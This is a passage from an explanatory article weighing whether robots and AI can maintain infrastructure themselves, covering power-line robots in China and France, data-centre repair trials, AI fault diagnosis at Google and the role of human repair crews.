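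of the time, so it is out of action for about four hours a year. The study itself calls this optimistic because the robots may share software, tools and power. If a tenth of each robot's downtime had a cause common to all four, the team would be out of action for at least 44 hours a year.

### Mines, poles and power lines

Lee also points to work that is scattered around the world, such as climbing telephone poles, crawling under buildings to connect cables and dealing with problems at a particular mine in Chile. Machines might do 99% of each job, but a person would have to be nearby for the remaining 1%. He expects firms to keep choosing specialised robots with a human helper, because this is cheaper than using humanoids.

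Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining work. Language models learned to write code, answer history questions and hold conversations at about the same time because developers trained them on broad data. She thinks training robots on a broad range of physical tasks could similarly teach them many skills at once.

Power lines are a good test of whether machines can maintain infrastructure, since they run through all kinds of terrain and some of the work is dangerous. In January 2026 a robot in Gansu province, China, fitted grounding rings to a live 10-kilovolt line in 25 minutes a set, compared with 60 minutes by hand. China Daily's *Live-line work robot debuts in Tianshui, Gansu* (2026) quotes a supervisor as saying that 26 provincial and municipal power companies already use the technology. An operator on the ground controls the robot, so it makes the work safer and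 faster but still requires line workers.

State Grid, which runs the grid in most of China, reportedly planned to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026 for 6.8 billion yuan (about $1 billion, as converted in Yang's *China plans to invest billions on a robot army*). Li's *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout* attributes the details to unnamed sources. Of the robots, 5,000 are four-legged machines that inspect equipment, and only 500 are humanoids for work on live lines. The budget allows 5 million yuan per humanoid, nearly 17 times the yearly cost of a human inspector. The plan's target is mostly autonomous operation by 2030. If State Grid gets close to that, it would be strong evidence for Cotra's side.

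Progress has been slower in France. The grid operator Enedis began a project to automate live-line work in 2018 and showed in 2021 that remotely operated arms could do the work. It has been developing a prototype since 2022, according to E.DSO's *A Robot for Live Maintenance on MV Overhead Lines* (2025).

### Inside data centres

Data centres should be easier for machines to maintain than mines or power lines. They are indoors, their layouts are known, and many of their owners develop AI themselves. If Cotra is right that the AI industry will automate its own work first, robots should appear in data centres early.

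Robots have appeared in data centres, but mostly for simpler jobs than repair. At Meta's Altoona site in Iowa, two robots have been practising cable work under supervision since June 2025 and are still slower than technicians. TechRepublic reports that Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, said the industry had produced "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution". Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, describe Microsoft's basic robots for cleaning and replacing network parts, but say a whole data centre able to maintain itself is "many years away".

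| Work | Stage reached by 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Moving racks and tracking stock at Meta | Routine service at several sites | Move some machines between buildings |
| Work on live lines in China | In use at many power companies | Control the robot from the ground |
| Replacing cables and reseating parts at Meta | Trials | Supervise, and do the regular repairs |
| Work on live lines in France | Prototype | Do the regular work |
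| Robots repairing robots in orbit | Design study | No such system in service yet |

Meta says it needs more skilled workers and has started programmes to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year. The shortage shows that robots can't yet do enough of this work, but it also makes automating it more profitable. It therefore supports Lee's view of the present but is weak evidence about the next ten years.

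### Unwritten knowledge

Chip factories also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine working.

Cotra replied that AI companies need more chips than the factories can supply, so firms have a strong reason to train AI on what those specialists do. She added that AI might learn well enough to work out the missing knowledge by experiment. Lee agreed that firms would try, but questioned whether replacing the workers would make a factory much more productive.

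Google's data centres provide a small test of the first reply. In *HardwareDx*, Wen, Markowitz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on records of technicians' repairs and on faults labelled by experts. When a new type of machine came out, the model identified the faults correctly in 72% of jobs, compared with 52% for an earlier version that had not learned from older machines. Four months later the newer model reached 94%. Some of the technicians' knowledge had evidently carried over to the new equipment. But experts needed many months to label the faults for each type of machine, and a chip factory may not have such complete records.

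### A small workforce directed by AI

Cotra also asked about a weaker milestone, in which a thousand or so people without special skills wear cameras and earpieces and carry out an AI's instructions. Lee thinks something like this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way. He thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because the tasks are so widely spread. Cotra guesses that today's AI also depends on tens of millions. Neither estimate is supported by much evidence yet, and Cotra wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how the number changes.

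Google already uses a limited form of this arrangement. A technician reseats or replaces the part the model identifies, and the machine goes back for testing. These technicians are trained, and experts take over the hardest cases. People who only knew how to follow the AI's instructions could not serve as a manual fallback when the AI failed.

### AI that finds faults

AI can make infrastructure less fragile well before robots do the repairs. Wen and colleagues randomly assigned machines to either their model or Google's existing diagnostic rules. The model cut average repair time by 18.3% on computers with Nvidia's H100 chips and by 16.1% on computers with Google's own chips. The H100 result is uncertain because it comes from only 225 repair periods, and its 95% range runs from about 3% to 33%. The result for Google's chips comes from 2,567 repair periods and has a 95% range of about 11%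 to 21%.

If a machine is normally down for 88 hours a year, making each repair a sixth shorter would reduce that to about 73 hours. This is useful, but adding a second, independent machine would reduce downtime far more.

The model also reduced the experts' practice. The share of H100 cases diagnosed automatically rose from 83% to 94%, which left the experts with about a third as many cases as before, probably the hardest ones. Bainbridge warned about this situation, although labelling faults may help the experts keep their skills.

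Predicting failures could prevent some outages. In October 2026, Chinese engineers finished testing a robot that checks a string of 35 insulators on a power line in six minutes. Its accuracy is above 95%, according to Global Times' *China develops intelligent diagnostic robot for insulators on electricity transmission lines*. At 95% accuracy for each insulator, it would misjudge an average of one or two insulators per string. AI can also help write software fixes, but the record so far doesn't show whether AI-driven patching prevents more outages than it causes.

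### If people keep doing the repairs

If Lee is right that people will still do 1% of the work in fifty years, that would be 1.7 million jobs in a country with 170 million workers today, many of them in repair. The economy would not meet the definition of full automation, but it would depend almost entirely on machines, because 1.7 million people could not do the work of the other 168 million by hand. The repair crews would probably also rely on machines to find faults, deliver parts and travel to the site.

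Human repair crews could protect such an economy from a software fault that stopped the machines and the repair robots together, but only if the crews' tools, transport and instructions worked without the failed system. The crews would also be in a strong position to demand higher pay, since a strike could eventually stop everything else. As in the weak-link models, the more these last workers earned, the more firms would gain by replacing them.
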